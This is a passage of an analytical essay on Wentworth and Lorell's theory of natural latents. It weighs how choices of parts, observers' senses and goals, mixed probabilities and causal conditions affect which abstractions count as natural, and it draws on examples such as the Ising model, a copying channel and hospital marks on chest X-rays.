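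That suggests a rule against shared measurements, which would deal with the vet's chart and prescription. But it is hard to say when two measurements are separate enough. Two photographs from different cameras may still share a light source or a photographer's taste. An investigator who calls them separate is claiming that their errors are independent once we know what was photographed, which is the mediation condition applied to instruments. The claim isn't hopelessly circular, because people can check scales with standard weights before they know anything about dogs. It does, however, require knowledge about the instruments that the definition of a natural latent doesn't supply.

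If the parts are the states of one system at two different times, someone has to choose how far apart those times are. Wentworth and Lorell consider systems that change at random from one step to the next, and suppose that after some number of steps, T, one component of the state is almost certainly the same while the rest has been thoroughly scrambled. That component is then approximately natural between the starting state and the state at step T.

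Different waiting times can give different latents. Ten minutes after someone stirs milk into hot coffee in a sealed, insulated kitchen, the swirls have gone but the coffee is still hotter than the air. By the next day the coffee and the air are at the same temperature. That temperature depends on the total energy in the kitchen, not on how hot the coffee was compared with the air. The coffee's own temperature is therefore part of the latent for an observer who compares states ten minutes apart, but not for one who compares states a day apart. Neither latent is an artefact, even though the observer's choice of waiting time determines which one appears.

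### Near and distant magnets

Wentworth and Lorell usually rely on a different safeguard, which is that many reasonable choices of parts should lead to approximately the same latent. The Ising model, a grid of tiny magnets that tend to line up with their neighbours, shows how this works and what it depends on. In the exact solution for an infinite square grid, about 96% of the magnets point the majority way when the tendency to line up is 13% stronger than the threshold at which the whole grid starts to favour one direction.

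Two neighbouring magnets are a poor choice of parts. Observing one magnet leaves 0.26 of the original 1 bit of uncertainty about the majority direction. The majority direction also fails to mediate between neighbours. If the majority points up, a magnet has about a 4% chance of pointing down, but if one of its neighbours points down, the chance rises to 28%. This is because magnets that point against the majority occur in patches, and the majority direction doesn't reveal where the patches are.

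Larger parts make the direction easier to read but don't remove the patches. If a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 magnets is cut down the middle, each pair of magnets facing each other across the cut still shares about 0.02 bits of information given the majority direction. The 1,000 pairs would share more than 20 bits in total if they were independent. They aren't quite, so this is only a rough guide, but the halves clearly share much information that a 1-bit latent leaves out.

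Distant parts work far better. The same grid contains 10,000 blocks of 10 by 10 magnets, which form nearly 50 million pairs. In fewer than one pair in a thousand do the blocks touch. At this strength a patch has little influence on magnets more than a dozen or so away, so in almost all the remaining pairs the blocks are nearly independent given the majority direction. Either block alone is nearly always enough to reveal that direction. Observers who choose their blocks at random will therefore almost always find the same latent.

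The blocks have to be far apart compared with the size of the patches, which depends on the system. Exactly at the threshold, there are patches of every size, and the correlation between two magnets halves only when they are sixteen times as far apart, so no fixed distance counts as far. Away from the threshold, an observer still has to know something about how the magnets affect one another to decide which parts are far enough apart.

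### Which divisions count?

Agreement between many divisions is impressive only if they are the right divisions to compare. The four samples from the dog and the teapot can be divided into two groups in seven ways.

| Division of the samples | Number of ways | Natural latent |
|---|---|---|
| One hair against everything else | 2 | Breed |
| One chip against everything else | 2 | Glaze |
| Both hairs against both chips | 1 | A constant |
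| One hair and one chip against the other two | 2 | Breed and glaze together |

No single latent is natural for the most divisions here, but with more samples the glued latent is. Ten hairs and ten chips can be divided into two groups in 524,287 ways. The pair (breed, glaze) is the natural latent for 522,242 of them, or 99.6%, because nearly every division puts some hairs and some chips in each group. Counting every division equally therefore favours the artefact. This means Wentworth and Lorell's advice to group many small parts into two large halves is safe for rolls of a single die, but not for a mixture of samples from different things.

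So "many divisions" has to mean many divisions of a suitable type. For physical systems, it makes sense to prefer compact regions of space. Influences travel through space and usually weaken with distance, so this preference reflects how the world works and not just how people like to describe it.

Another approach is to judge a division by its results. In slides on the natural abstraction hypothesis, Wentworth says that, in experience, people can pick chunks of the world whose summaries for distant purposes are small. This would favour putting the whole dog in one chunk and the whole teapot in another, since the two chunks then share nothing. Small summaries can't be the only standard, though attractive for finding the boundaries of objects, because we can always get them trivially by putting all the related information in one chunk.

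A change of variables can remove what two parts have in common without losing any information. Suppose the length and height of dogs jointly follow a bell curve with a correlation of 0.8, in units that give them equal spread. They share 0.74 bits, largely because both depend on the dog's size. Someone else might record the sum and difference of length and height instead. Each pair of numbers can be worked out from the other, so they contain the same information. But the sum and difference are independent, because the dog's size is now entirely in the sum, and so their natural latent is a constant.

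Recombining quantities can also create a dependence between them. Take two unrelated quantities that follow bell curves, such as the loudness of a dog and the weight of a teapot, and choose units so that the first has three times the spread of the second. Their sum and difference have a correlation of 0.8 and share 0.74 bits of information. An observer whose instruments recorded only sums and differences would look for a latent variable to explain this dependence, even though the original quantities are independent.

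The definition gives no reason to prefer length and height to their sums and differences, just as it gives no reason to prefer green to grue. Most people will object that length and height are real features and that the sums and differences are contrived, and they may be right. But the robustness of clusters to the choice of axes doesn't justify that preference either, because it too assumes a range of sensible axes. A reader of an earlier post by Wentworth and Lorell described an ontology, for these purposes, as a choice of variables, and added that it is an open question which properties of environments and agents produce many natural latents.

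Philosophers call this the problem of similarity. If any grouping counts as a property, every pair of things shares endlessly many properties, so counting shared properties can't tell us which things are similar. Quine argued in a 1969 essay that people can start grouping things because they are born with standards of similarity. Natural selection has fitted those standards to the regularities that mattered to our ancestors, and mature sciences gradually replace them with theories.

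David Lewis held that how natural a property is depends on the world rather than on anyone's interests. He thought that a small minority of properties are perfectly natural, that physics tries to discover them, and that other properties are more natural the more simply they can be defined in terms of these. On this view, *dog or teapot* is less natural than *dog*.

Both views supply ways to divide the world, but each creates a problem for the theory of natural latents. If Quine is right, humans agree on how to divide the world partly because they are related. This gives less reason to expect agreement from a mind with a different history, although selection would push any evolved mind towards divisions that work. If Lewis is right, any observer could in principle find the right variables, but the theory needs a list of natural properties to start from.

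The theory would still be useful with such a list. Starting from the positions and velocities of molecules, it can explain why temperature is a good summary and the tenth decimal place of one molecule's speed is not. We can use it to work out which complicated variables are natural, but only if we already have simple ones that are.

### Observers with different senses

An observer's senses limit the choice of parts before any deliberate division begins. *Abstractions are not Natural* argues that two systems form the same abstractions almost entirely because the systems are alike, not because the world lends itself to those abstractions. Its simplest case compares a colour camera with a black-and-white one, which has no abstraction of blue because it can't detect colour. The essay suggests that a designer could remove any abstraction in the same way, by building a system that can't detect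 what the abstraction depends on.

The earlier result about hairs and bags answers part of this. A black-and-white picture can be computed from a colour picture of the same scene. So if the two observers divide the scene in the same way, every latent that is natural for the black-and-white observer is a function of any latent that explains the colour observer's pictures. The concept of a shape is therefore guaranteed to carry over to the colour observer, but the concept of blue may not carry over to the black-and-white observer.

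Often neither observer has the richer senses. Bees can see ultraviolet but not red, and the reverse is true of people. Neither can compute what the other sees, so the theorem guarantees translation only for latents that show up in what both can detect.

Wentworth accepts this kind of dependence in Soto's *Natural abstractions are observer-dependent* (2024), a dialogue between the two about gases. Soto suggests that pressure is a useful concept only because people care about large-scale patterns, and that someone who cared about the exact position of one molecule would have no use for it. Wentworth replies that such a person still couldn't do better than pressure, temperature and volume. Collisions make the molecule's later position unpredictable without extremely precise measurements of the earlier state, which ordinary observers don't have.

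Soto replies that pressure gives no information about where a particular molecule is. Both points can be true, since the best available summary may be almost useless for a particular question. The phrase "ordinary observers" is important to the definition. Pressure, temperature and volume are enough partly because these observers' instruments are limited, and an observer with different instruments might need a different summary. Soto draws this conclusion explicitly, and Wentworth agrees.

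But observers can extend their senses. People can't see infrared light, microwaves or radio waves, yet they have concepts of all three because they built instruments that detect them. Wentworth gives this example in a comment on *Abstractions are not Natural*, where he argues that observers with different senses can still converge, but need to be more capable to do it. Soto thinks it plausible that observers who keep extending their senses will end up with similar concepts. He expects the order of their discoveries to leave some differences, and would like a quantitative argument that these are small.

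A reader of the dialogue gave another reason to expect agreement. Even if concepts depend on the observer, the reader argued, the world makes some of them much more powerful than others, and the best ones let an observer predict or control many other things. Soto replied that for any concept, we can define as many things as we like that it helps to control. Counting them is pointless until we say which ones matter. The vote among 524,287 divisions went wrong for the same reason.

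### Observers with different goals

To isolate the effect of goals, *Abstractions are not Natural* describes a game on a 6-by-6 grid of squares, each of which starts randomly black or white. A system sees the whole grid, moves a cursor one square at a time, and can flip the colour of the square under it. One system scores a point for every black square in the top half and every white square in the bottom half. Another scores for every white square on the outer rim and every black square in the 4-by-4 block inside it.

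A system with plenty of memory could play perfectly with a separate instruction for each square, and would need no abstractions. If both systems have to use short programs, however, the first will probably represent the board as a top half and a bottom half, and the second as a rim and a middle. The board, sensors and limits are the same for both, but they would form different concepts because their goals differ. This is a thought experiment, and the essay doesn't report training any such systems.

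The game is also an unusual environment, because at the start every square is independent of every other. The only natural latent is therefore a constant, and all of the structure has to come from the players' goals. The game shows that goals can determine which grouping is chosen when nothing in the environment favours any of them, but not that they would still do so if the environment contained a strong pattern.

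One commenter added such a pattern by putting both systems on the same board. Each then has to predict the other's moves, so each has a reason to learn all four concepts. If the systems instead play perfectly on separate boards, the finished boards differ in 18 squares, nine on the left and nine on the right. Someone who finds one of these boards without knowing who played can identify the player's goal from either half alone. The goal is therefore an exact natural latent over the left and right halves, even for an observer with no interest in winning either game.

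*Abstractions are not Natural* concludes that two systems will converge only if they have similar senses, environments, constraints and goals. With that many qualifications, the hypothesis could be reduced to the claim that identical systems form identical concepts.

In his comment, Wentworth accepts only one of the four conditions, that the environments must be mostly the same. He expects each environment to have a discrete set of abstractions. Weak or specialised agents use only some of these, and agents with similar senses and goals tend to use similar subsets. Agents with general-purpose abilities can pick up any of them when needed. He says one of the clearest ways to falsify the hypothesis would be to find that such general agents failed to converge because their goals or constraints differed. The grid game is not such a case, because neither goal rewards general abilities.

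He claims that reasoning has to use natural abstractions if it is to be both correct and computationally efficient. An agent could avoid them by simulating everything at the level of quantum physics, but this would take exponentially more computation.

In his dialogue with Soto, Wentworth explains why he expects agents with different goals to need the same abstractions. In some games, the players don't find out how to win until late in the game. Until then, it makes sense to gather resources and information and to build tools that will be useful whatever the winning condition turns out to be. Wentworth thinks that many real goals are like this, and that an agent pursuing them benefits from being able to use nearly any abstraction its environment offers.

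This makes the hypothesis testable in principle, if someone can measure an agent's general ability without looking at its concepts. Otherwise, a defender could dismiss any agent that lacked an expected concept as not general enough. The test also depends on what counts as picking up a concept. People needed years of study to understand the dance honeybees use to tell one another where food is. *Abstractions are not Natural* treats this as a poor example of convergence, because people learned the bees' abstraction only by setting out to understand bees. Wentworth thinks it is enough that people could learn it once they paid attention.

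His standard seems too easy to meet if it requires only that an agent be able to learn the concept. A general-purpose learner can pick up *dog or teapot* from a single sentence of explanation. To exclude that concept, the hypothesis has to be that capable agents will come to rely on a concept without being taught it, because it lets them reason with less effort. The honeybee case is then less clear, since the concept is useful mainly to those who want to predict bees.

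The essay mentions a way to make the disagreement more precise, from a conversation with the researcher Alex Altair. Perhaps a small change in an agent's goals changes its abstractions only slightly, and a large change in its abstractions requires exponentially different goals. Abstractions could then be natural even though sufficiently strange goals would produce strange abstractions. Testing this would require measures of the distance between goals and between sets of abstractions.

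### Categories that serve many agents

Franklin-Hall, in *Natural Kinds as Categorical Bottlenecks*, defines natural kinds as the categories that work well both for actual scientists and for most of their "neighbours", who are possible inquirers with somewhat different scientific aims and mental abilities. These categories are bottlenecks in the sense that many different purposes lead to the same few categories.

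The account responds to two unsatisfactory alternatives. The first is the view that natural kinds are completely independent of us. The problem with this view is that scientists choose categories partly to suit the questions they ask. Franklin-Hall cites Robin Hendry's suggestion that if early chemists had cared more about the speed of reactions, they might have classified elements by atomic weight as well as atomic number. If the true kinds are completely independent of such interests, our categories would match them only by remarkable luck.

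The other alternative is that natural kinds are whatever categories best serve our own purposes. Then if people wanted only to pick out three particular ceiling fans and a geranium, those four objects would form a natural kind. Allowing only scientific purposes avoids this result, but kinds would still change too easily with scientists' interests. Some features of the immune system vary widely within a species, and patterns of tooth wear can depend more on where an animal lives than on its species. Scientists who studied only these traits would need categories other than species. On Franklin-Hall's account, species would still be natural kinds, because they would serve most of the neighbouring inquirers.

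Such widely useful categories are possible for two reasons. First, properties occur in clusters, so people interested in different properties of dogs will often still want the category *dog*. Second, some things play a part in many different systems. Neurons, for example, help explain the behaviour of both snails and seals, so people with different interests will have a use for the category *neuron*.

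The account's results for the constructions with hairs, chips and crops are sensible. An inquirer interested in dogs can use the breed but has no use for the pair (breed, glaze), and one interested in china can likewise use the glaze but has no use for the pair. The ten pixels that two crops happen to share are no use to anyone who crops the picture differently. In the grid game, *top half* is useful to one player but not the other, so it isn't a bottleneck between them.

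On this view, a category is more objective the more it stays the same across different points of view, but it is never wholly independent of observers. So if capable agents failed to converge, Wentworth's prediction would be false, whereas Franklin-Hall would conclude that the categories in question were not natural kinds. The accounts also differ in which observers they allow. In the translatability theorem, Bob can have any latent that explains the parts, however strange his mind, but he must accept Alice's parts and her probabilities. Franklin-Hall's inquirers can't be too unlike us, though they can study entirely different features of the world.

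Franklin-Hall thinks that people can judge intuitively how much an inquirer can differ from us and still belong to our neighbourhood. An inquirer who shares all our aims except an interest in wombats is closer to us than one who wants only to compare the speeds at which animals move. The account openly leaves it to us to decide what makes inquirers similar and where the neighbourhood ends. It also assumes a privileged set of features, since properties cluster much less obviously if we count highly disjunctive ones, and Franklin-Hall concedes that excluding them is notoriously hard to justify. An inquirer who sorted the world into bags of hair and china would find different clusters, and we can exclude that inquirer from the neighbourhood only by relying on our own view of which divisions are reasonable.

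## Stability under changed conditions, and causes

The translatability theorem assumes that Alice and Bob assign exactly the same probabilities to the parts. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, a 2024 post by Wentworth and Lorell, gives a counterexample showing that nearly equal probabilities don't guarantee nearly equal latents. This makes the theorem much less useful, because real observers never agree exactly.

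### A channel that copies or scrambles

A sender puts a random message of a million bits into a channel, and a million bits come out. The parts are the input, X1, and the output, X2. Alice is almost certain that the channel copies its input, while Bob is almost certain that it is broken and its output is random. Each gives the other's hypothesis a probability of 2^-50, or about one in a thousand trillion.

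For Alice, the message X1 is a natural latent. It mediates exactly, because any variable mediates between itself and anything else. She can also read it off the output unless the channel is broken, in which case she is missing all million bits. Her redundancy error is therefore about 1,000,000 × 2^-50 ≈ 10^-9 bits. For Bob, a constant is a natural latent. It is redundant because he knows its value without looking at the input or the output. Its mediation error is the information he expects the input and output to share, which is also about 10^-9 bits.

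Both latents are nearly perfect, but one contains a million bits about the channel and the other contains none. Yet the KL divergence between Alice's probabilities and Bob's is only about 50 bits in either direction. Alice expects the output to match the input, and Bob assigns any particular matching pair about 2^-50 times the probability Alice does.

No fixed multiple of the divergence can limit how far apart two natural latents are. With a message of N bits and a probability of 2^-M for the other hypothesis, the errors are about N/2^M bits and the divergence is about M bits, but the latents differ by N bits. If M is 100 and N is 2^50, the errors are about 10^-15 bits and the divergence is about 100 bits, while the latents differ by about 10^15 bits.

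We could object that 50 bits is not a small divergence, because Bob is practically certain of what Alice considers practically impossible, and a single use of the channel would show which of them is right. Wentworth and Lorell accept that the two sets of probabilities are intuitively very different and consider using another measure of closeness. They are reluctant to give up KL divergence because they hope to connect their theory to thermodynamics, which uses the same mathematics.

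Even a much smaller divergence can produce a large error. Suppose Alice becomes certain that the channel copies, while a third observer gives a 0.7% chance that it scrambles. Measured from Alice's side, the divergence is only 0.01 bits. But the third observer's redundancy error for the message is about 7,000 bits, because 0.7% of the time the output contains no information about the message. That error is only 0.7% of the message, so the latent is still a good one if we judge its error as a proportion. Judging the error this way does not help in the original example.

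### Resampling the parts

Wentworth and Lorell's most developed remedy is to choose a particular natural latent for each observer. They build it by *resampling*, which means redrawing each part at random from its probabilities given all the other parts. The redrawn values together form the latent.

Suppose the parts are three batches of 500 rolls of a loaded die. To redraw the first batch, someone estimates the die's bias from the other two batches and simulates 500 new rolls. The new batch reflects the bias but has nothing else in common with the old one. Resampling therefore keeps what the parts share and replaces the details specific to each part with fresh noise. If any good natural latent exists, the resampled one also satisfies the conditions, with errors at most a fixed multiple of that latent's. The original proof requires at least three parts, so it doesn't cover the channel, but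 Wentworth and Lorell work that case out directly.

The resampled latent for the channel consists of two strings, a redrawn input and a redrawn output. Alice expects both to be copies of the message. Bob expects both to be noise and gives each a 2^-50 chance of being a copy.

The two observers now agree fairly well about what each value of the latent would imply. If the strings match, even Bob concludes that the channel worked and that this string was the message, since a million bits would hardly ever match by chance. If they don't match, Bob treats them as noise, while Alice still suspects that at least one is a copy. She gives Bob's typical pair of messages about 2^-100 times the probability he does, so they differ by about 100 bits, which is small compared with a million.

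In an addition to the post, Wentworth and Lorell extend this to any pair of observers. If their probabilities for n parts diverge by D bits, their probabilities for the resampled latent, given all the parts, diverge by at most n × D bits on average. D is the sum of the divergence over all the parts but one and the divergence over the remaining part given the others. Redrawing that part adds only the second term, which can't exceed D, and there are n parts to redraw. For the channel, the limit is 2 × 50 = 100 bits.

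Wentworth and Lorell call the bound "mediocre" because with a thousand parts it allows a thousand times the original divergence. They suggest using only a few parts at a time, and they expect a better proof to reduce the factor of n.

Resampling gives weaker agreement than translation. Alice and Bob have something like a shared dictionary, but Bob thinks nearly every entry he will look up is meaningless. Their latents still differ by about a million bits in how much information they carry about the channel. Bob's latent is also almost entirely random noise, so it satisfies only the lenient stochastic definition, not the deterministic one that the translatability theorem depends on.

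### Should a small update change a category?

Several commenters on *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* doubted that natural latents ought to be stable in this way. One imagined an experiment that decides between two competing theories for predicting human brain activity. The result might take only a few bits to state, but researchers who read it would start to divide the brain into different parts. The commenter added that the amount of information researchers receive has little to do with how much their categories change. A researcher could be convinced by the raw data, by the paper, or by its abstract and the names on it, and would end up with the same new categories each time.

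Another commenter compared such changes to phase changes. In the Ising model, for example, cooling the magnet to just below its critical temperature changes the natural latent over distant regions from a constant to the direction in which most of the tiny magnets point. The commenter still preferred such thresholds to be rare, since categories that changed at every small update would be useless.

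Another suggestion was that realistic observers would find a latent for each incompatible hypothesis and keep track of how probable each hypothesis is, rather than try to find one latent for a blend of them. This fits the channel example well, because Alice and Bob agree completely about what to expect if the channel works and what to expect if it is broken. If both have a variable for whether it works, the translatability theorem applies within each case, and they disagree only about how likely the channel is to be working.

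This works because each observer has already thought of the other's hypothesis, so it helps less when one of them has a hypothesis that has never occurred to the other. Alice's and Bob's probabilities mix the same two components, a copying channel and a scrambling channel, in different proportions. We can therefore also test stability by asking which latents remain natural when the proportions change.

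### Natural over every mixture

*A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution Is Natural*, another of Wentworth and Lorell's 2024 posts, starts from the question of what makes the redness of a marker the same property as the redness of a car. The solution proposed for this problem with adjectives, described earlier, was to imagine an object that might be either of two things. The theorem behind it concerns several probability distributions over the same parts, such as one for patches of a marker and one for patches of a car. If a latent whose value is always assigned by the same rule is natural over the mixture of these distributions, whatever their weights, it is also natural over each distribution.

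The proof is trivial, because "whatever the weights" includes putting all the weight on one component. Wentworth and Lorell therefore offer a stronger version, which requires the latent to be natural at only one set of weights. Its errors must also be locally flat there, meaning that a tiny change in the weights leaves the errors unchanged to a first approximation. Each component's error is then supposed to be at most the mixture's error divided by the component's weight.

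For redundancy, this limit holds even without the flatness condition. A component that makes up a tenth of the mixture can have at most ten times the mixture's redundancy error. The limit also explains the tiny mixtures. Alice's redundancy error for the message is about 10^-9 bits, and she gives the scrambling channel a weight of 2^-50. Dividing the error by the weight gives a limit of about a million bits for the scrambling channel, which is the error the message has there.

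For mediation, however, a counterexample derived from the definitions shows that the stronger version is false. Two fair coins always match in one component and always differ in the other. When the components are mixed equally, the coins are independent, so a constant is an exact natural latent. Its mediation error is zero, which is the minimum, so the error is also locally flat. But within either component, a constant leaves one bit of dependence between the coins unexplained. The mistake in the published proof is to average logarithms using one component's probabilities and then treat the results as though each component's own probabilities had been used.

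This problem does not arise if the errors are exactly zero over some range of weights, however narrow. Exact mediation can be written as polynomial equations in the weights, and polynomials that are equal over a range are equal everywhere, so the latent is exactly natural over every component. If the errors are only approximately zero, the guarantee weakens as the range narrows.

One commenter on *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution Is Natural* explained how the theorem could expose a bad component. A trading firm predicts closing share prices by averaging several models. It finds a latent, "market factors", that it can estimate from either half of the shares and that explains why the halves move together. If both remain true however the firm weights its models, market factors must be natural in all of them. But if one model draws prices at random, the latent will fail as the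 firm gives that model more weight, because random prices contain no information about the market.

Another commenter hoped that varying the proportion of cars to apples in a collection would isolate their redness. When the collection is 99% cars and 1% apples, the natural latent is mostly about cars. The commenter suggested that a latent that has to work for every proportion should lose everything specific to cars or to apples, leaving only their common colour.

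A latent can be natural over every component of a mixture without being natural over the mixture itself. Suppose that any patch of an object reveals the object's colour and whether it is a car or an apple, and that patches share nothing else. Colour alone is then natural for cars and for apples, but not for a mixture of the two, because it leaves out which kind of object the patches come from. If the mixture is equal and colour is independent of the kind of object, the missing information is 1 bit. The pair (colour, object) is natural for any proportion of cars to apples.

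To isolate colour, we have to look within each component. Among the cars, object type is constant, so it explains nothing, while colour still explains why the patches match. We can test for artefacts of pooling in the same way. If a latent explains a lot in a combined collection but nothing within any one source, it is only a label for the source.

### A hospital's mark on its scans

Suppose half of a collection of chest scans comes from an emergency hospital, where 90% of patients have a lung disease, and half comes from a screening clinic, where 10% do. Each site's machine also gives the whole image a characteristic brightness. If we cut every scan down the middle, each half shows both whether the patient has the disease and which site made the scan, and the halves have nothing else in common. We derive the following figures from the definitions and give them in bits.

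| Scans compared | Information the halves share | Left unexplained by the disease | Left unexplained by the mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hospitals together | 1.47 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| One hospital only | 0.47 | 0 | 0.47 |
| Diseased patients only | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0 |

Either half alone determines both latents, so all the redundancy errors are zero. In the combined collection, the mark passes the test exactly as well as the disease does. The full natural latent is the mark and the disease together.

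We can tell the mark and the disease apart by looking at one hospital at a time, because the mark is then constant while the disease is an exact natural latent. But this depends on how we divide the collection. The last row shows that if we compare only diseased patients, the disease is constant and the mark is the exact natural latent. We sort by hospital because we already suspect that the hospital is the nuisance.

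It is better to add a part from outside the scan. If a blood test also reveals the disease, the two parts can be the whole scan and the blood test. The disease is then an exact natural latent of 1 bit. The mark fails both conditions by 0.47 bits. The blood test is only indirect evidence about which hospital the patient attended, and knowing the hospital isn't enough to tell whether the patient is ill. However, if each hospital's laboratory also leaves its own mark on the blood test, the problem returns.

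Intervening on the mark also separates the two. If someone edits the scans to give each one of the two marks at random, the patients' illness doesn't change, but the mark stops predicting the disease, and the uncertainty about the disease given only the mark rises from 0.47 bits to 1 bit. If a doctor instead cures the disease, the shadows in both halves of the next scan disappear and the blood test changes, but the mark remains.

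Researchers have met this problem in practice. In *Variable Generalization Performance of a Deep Learning Model to Detect Pneumonia in Chest Radiographs* (2018), Zech and colleagues used 158,323 X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and Indiana University's hospital network. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images but 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health. They scored neural networks on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and ranking every image with pneumonia above every image without it scores 1.

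A network trained on images from Mount Sinai and the National Institutes of Health scored 0.931 on new images from the same two places, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana. Ranking the Mount Sinai and National Institutes of Health images only by their source would have scored 0.861. Another network could identify the source of more than 99.9% of these images. The source was highly redundant across the parts of an image, because many regions helped to reveal it, especially the corners, where technicians often place a metal marker.

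The researchers then selected training images so that pneumonia was equally common at both sources, and the network did about as well on the Indiana images as on those from the original sources. When they instead made pneumonia ten times as common at one source as at the other, the network scored higher on images from those sources but not on the Indiana images.

In *AI for Radiographic COVID-19 Detection Selects Shortcuts over Signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) found that networks trained to detect COVID-19 relied partly on text markers printed on the X-rays. Swapping the markers between images changed the networks' predictions, although the lungs shown were the same.

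Adding hospitals to the training data does not always help. In *When More Is Less*, Compton and colleagues (2023) tested combinations of four public chest X-ray collections and nine diagnoses. In 43% of cases, training on two hospitals instead of one lowered accuracy for whichever patient group the network served worst. They attribute this to the correlation that pooling creates between disease and hospital.

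All these studies concern what trained networks relied on, and none measured mediation. They show that a feature can be easy to read from many parts of an image, and very useful for prediction in the data at hand, without carrying any information about the patient that would still hold at another hospital.

### Common causes and selected samples

The hospital's mark is real. The X-ray machine causes the brightness of both halves of the scan, and an engineer who services such machines might find the mark more interesting than the disease. But it is a mistake to treat the mark as a sign of something in the lungs. This suggests adding a causal condition to the definition, requiring that a latent cause the similarity between the parts.

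The philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed a principle of this kind in *The Direction of Time* (1956). If two events occur together more often than chance would predict, and neither causes the other, then they have a common cause. Once we know whether the common cause occurred, one event should no longer be evidence about the other, which is the mediation condition. For example, two lamps in a house often go out together because of a power cut. If we already know there was a power cut, we learn nothing new about one lamp from seeing the other go out.

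But a variable can mediate without being a cause. An electricity company's perfect log of power cuts explains the correlation between the lamps as well as the power cuts themselves do. The log and the power cuts are equivalent latents, so no condition on probabilities can distinguish them. Only an intervention can, because crossing out an entry in the log doesn't turn the lamps back on.

Correlations can also arise without a common cause, because of how the sample was selected. Suppose 10% of people have pneumonia and 10% have a broken leg, independently, and a hospital admits all the people who have at least one of the two, and only them. Among its patients, 10% of those with a broken leg have pneumonia, compared with 100% of those without one. The two conditions share 0.75 bits of information among the patients and none in the population. This effect is called Berkson's paradox, after the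 statistician Joseph Berkson, who described it in 1946.

Selection can even produce an exact natural latent. If someone tosses two coins many times and keeps only the results that match, the shared result is an exact natural latent over the two coins, with an entropy of 1 bit. Nothing connects the coins except the decision about which tosses to keep. The latent is an artefact in the strict sense, and keeping all the tosses makes it disappear.

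Requiring a common cause would therefore exclude a real class of artefacts, but it would also exclude some latents that we want to keep. The average energy of a sealed gas is a natural latent between the gas's earlier and later states, but these states don't need a common cause, because the earlier one produces the later one. Regions of a gas have the same temperature partly because they exchange heat with one another.

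The philosopher Elliott Sober objected to Reichenbach's principle with the example of sea levels in Venice and bread prices in Britain, which have both risen over the centuries for unrelated reasons. Suppose we pick a year at random and take the sea level and bread price in that year as the parts. If both rise steadily enough, we can work out the year from either one, and once we know the year, we learn nothing about one from the other. The year is then an approximate natural latent, but it is hardly a cause of either, and no event connects them.

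The example also shows that a causal condition matters when a latent variable is used to guide interventions. If the British government subsidised bread, the price would fall, but the sea level in Venice would not. The year is an adequate latent variable for dating an old record, but not for working out how to prevent floods.

### Clusters held together by a mechanism

The philosopher Richard Boyd offered a looser causal condition. On his view, a natural kind is a cluster of properties plus some mechanism that makes them occur together. Dogs share fur, four legs and a keen nose because they inherit them from common ancestors, breed with one another and develop in similar ways. No such mechanism links the properties of dogs to those of teapots, so *dog or teapot* is not a natural kind.

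Buckner explains that Boyd's account has two halves. One describes the role that scientists expect members of the kind to play, often as a list of properties. The other describes the underlying structures that explain why members can play that role. A term names a natural kind in a science when the two halves fit together well enough for that science's needs. For natural latents, the first half corresponds roughly to a membership latent over features, and the second adds a requirement beyond mediation and redundancy.

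Boyd's mechanisms can be outside the members of a kind, so the hospital's mark can't be excluded just because its mechanism is outside the patient. Buckner's example is harmless animals that resemble poisonous ones. Biologists have been surprised at how poor the resemblance often is, and one study suggests that the way predators generalise from a bad meal may explain it. The predators' learning happens outside the harmless animals but helps to keep their appearance as it is.

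Boyd's account can still exclude the mark as a medical category, because the X-ray machine doesn't explain the properties that doctors expect a disease to have, such as its symptoms and its response to treatment. For the engineer who services the machines, the mark might count as a natural category. Whether a latent is an artefact therefore depends partly on what it is supposed to describe, here the scans or the patients.

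Causal mechanisms also produce trivial patterns, so a causal condition can establish that a pattern is real, but not that it is worth a category. The green lines that Bob received from Alice had a causal history. Similarly, suppose a factory prints the same random 20-digit number on every box and its lid. The number is an exact natural latent of about 66 bits, far more than it takes to specify what kind of animal something is. The two copies have a common cause in the printer, and changing the number in its memory changes both. But the number supports almost no inference beyond matching a box to its lid.

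Boyd's emphasis on clusters helps here, since a number that appears in two places is not a cluster of different properties. But this answer depends on counting different properties, which brings back the problem of similarity. Someone could describe the printed number as 20 properties, one for each digit.

Other useful categories don't have a single mechanism. The name *jade* covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which look and feel similar but have different chemical compositions. A carver can treat them as one material for many purposes, but a chemist can't. Jade is two kinds if each kind must have one underlying structure. But if we let a kind have a different mechanism for each of its parts, we need some other reason to rule out a kind made up of dogs and teapots.

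Buckner treats this as a matter of degree. In the best case, members of a kind have similar surface properties because their underlying structures are very similar. In a weaker case, the surface properties vary continuously, but adjustments to one type of structure explain the variation. In a still weaker case, both the surface properties and the underlying structures change gradually from one supposed kind to the next, so the facts don't determine where the boundary lies, as with the Arctic gulls.

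He thinks species are a particularly awkward case, because natural selection works on inherited differences between their members. The mechanisms that make dogs resemble one another also explain why the resemblance is incomplete. Someone could define *dog* more neatly by ignoring this variation, but would then leave out part of the explanation of how dogs came to share their properties.

### Usefulness for acting on the world

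If causes matter because they let people change things, usefulness for action could itself be a condition. A reader of Wentworth and Lorell's work on natural latents has suggested adding it to the definition, since the reader thinks people care about abstractions mainly for what they can do with them. The reader uses Wentworth and Lorell's example of a gear. You can tell from any part of a rigid gear how far the whole gear has turned, so its rotation is redundant. Because the gear is rigid, pushing on one tooth also turns the whole gear.

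Prediction and control often go together, but not always. A barometer's needle is good evidence that a storm is coming, but moving the needle won't change the weather. A definition based only on probabilities treats variables that only predict an outcome the same as those that can also be used to control it.

A commenter on *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* proposed applying this idea to the distance between observers. People use abstractions to predict the world in order to control it, so two observers' probabilities should count as close if they lead to similar actions. The measure would have to compare what the observers expect to happen after an intervention, as well as what they expect to see.

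This proposal handles the channel case sensibly. Alice would send an important message through the channel and Bob would look for another one, so the two count as far apart, even if only a few bits of evidence would change their minds. We should then expect their latents to be very different. The proposal was only a sketch, though, and neither the commenter nor the post proves that observers who are close in this sense must have similar natural latents.

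Usefulness also distinguishes the disease from the mark for anyone who wants to treat patients. Clearing up the infection changes the fever, the blood test and the next scan, whereas changing the mark does nothing for the patient. But the mark could be useful to an administrator deciding where to send extra nurses, because it identifies the hospital with more sick patients. A category's usefulness depends on who is using it and for what purpose, just as the players of the grid game formed different groupings because they had different goals.

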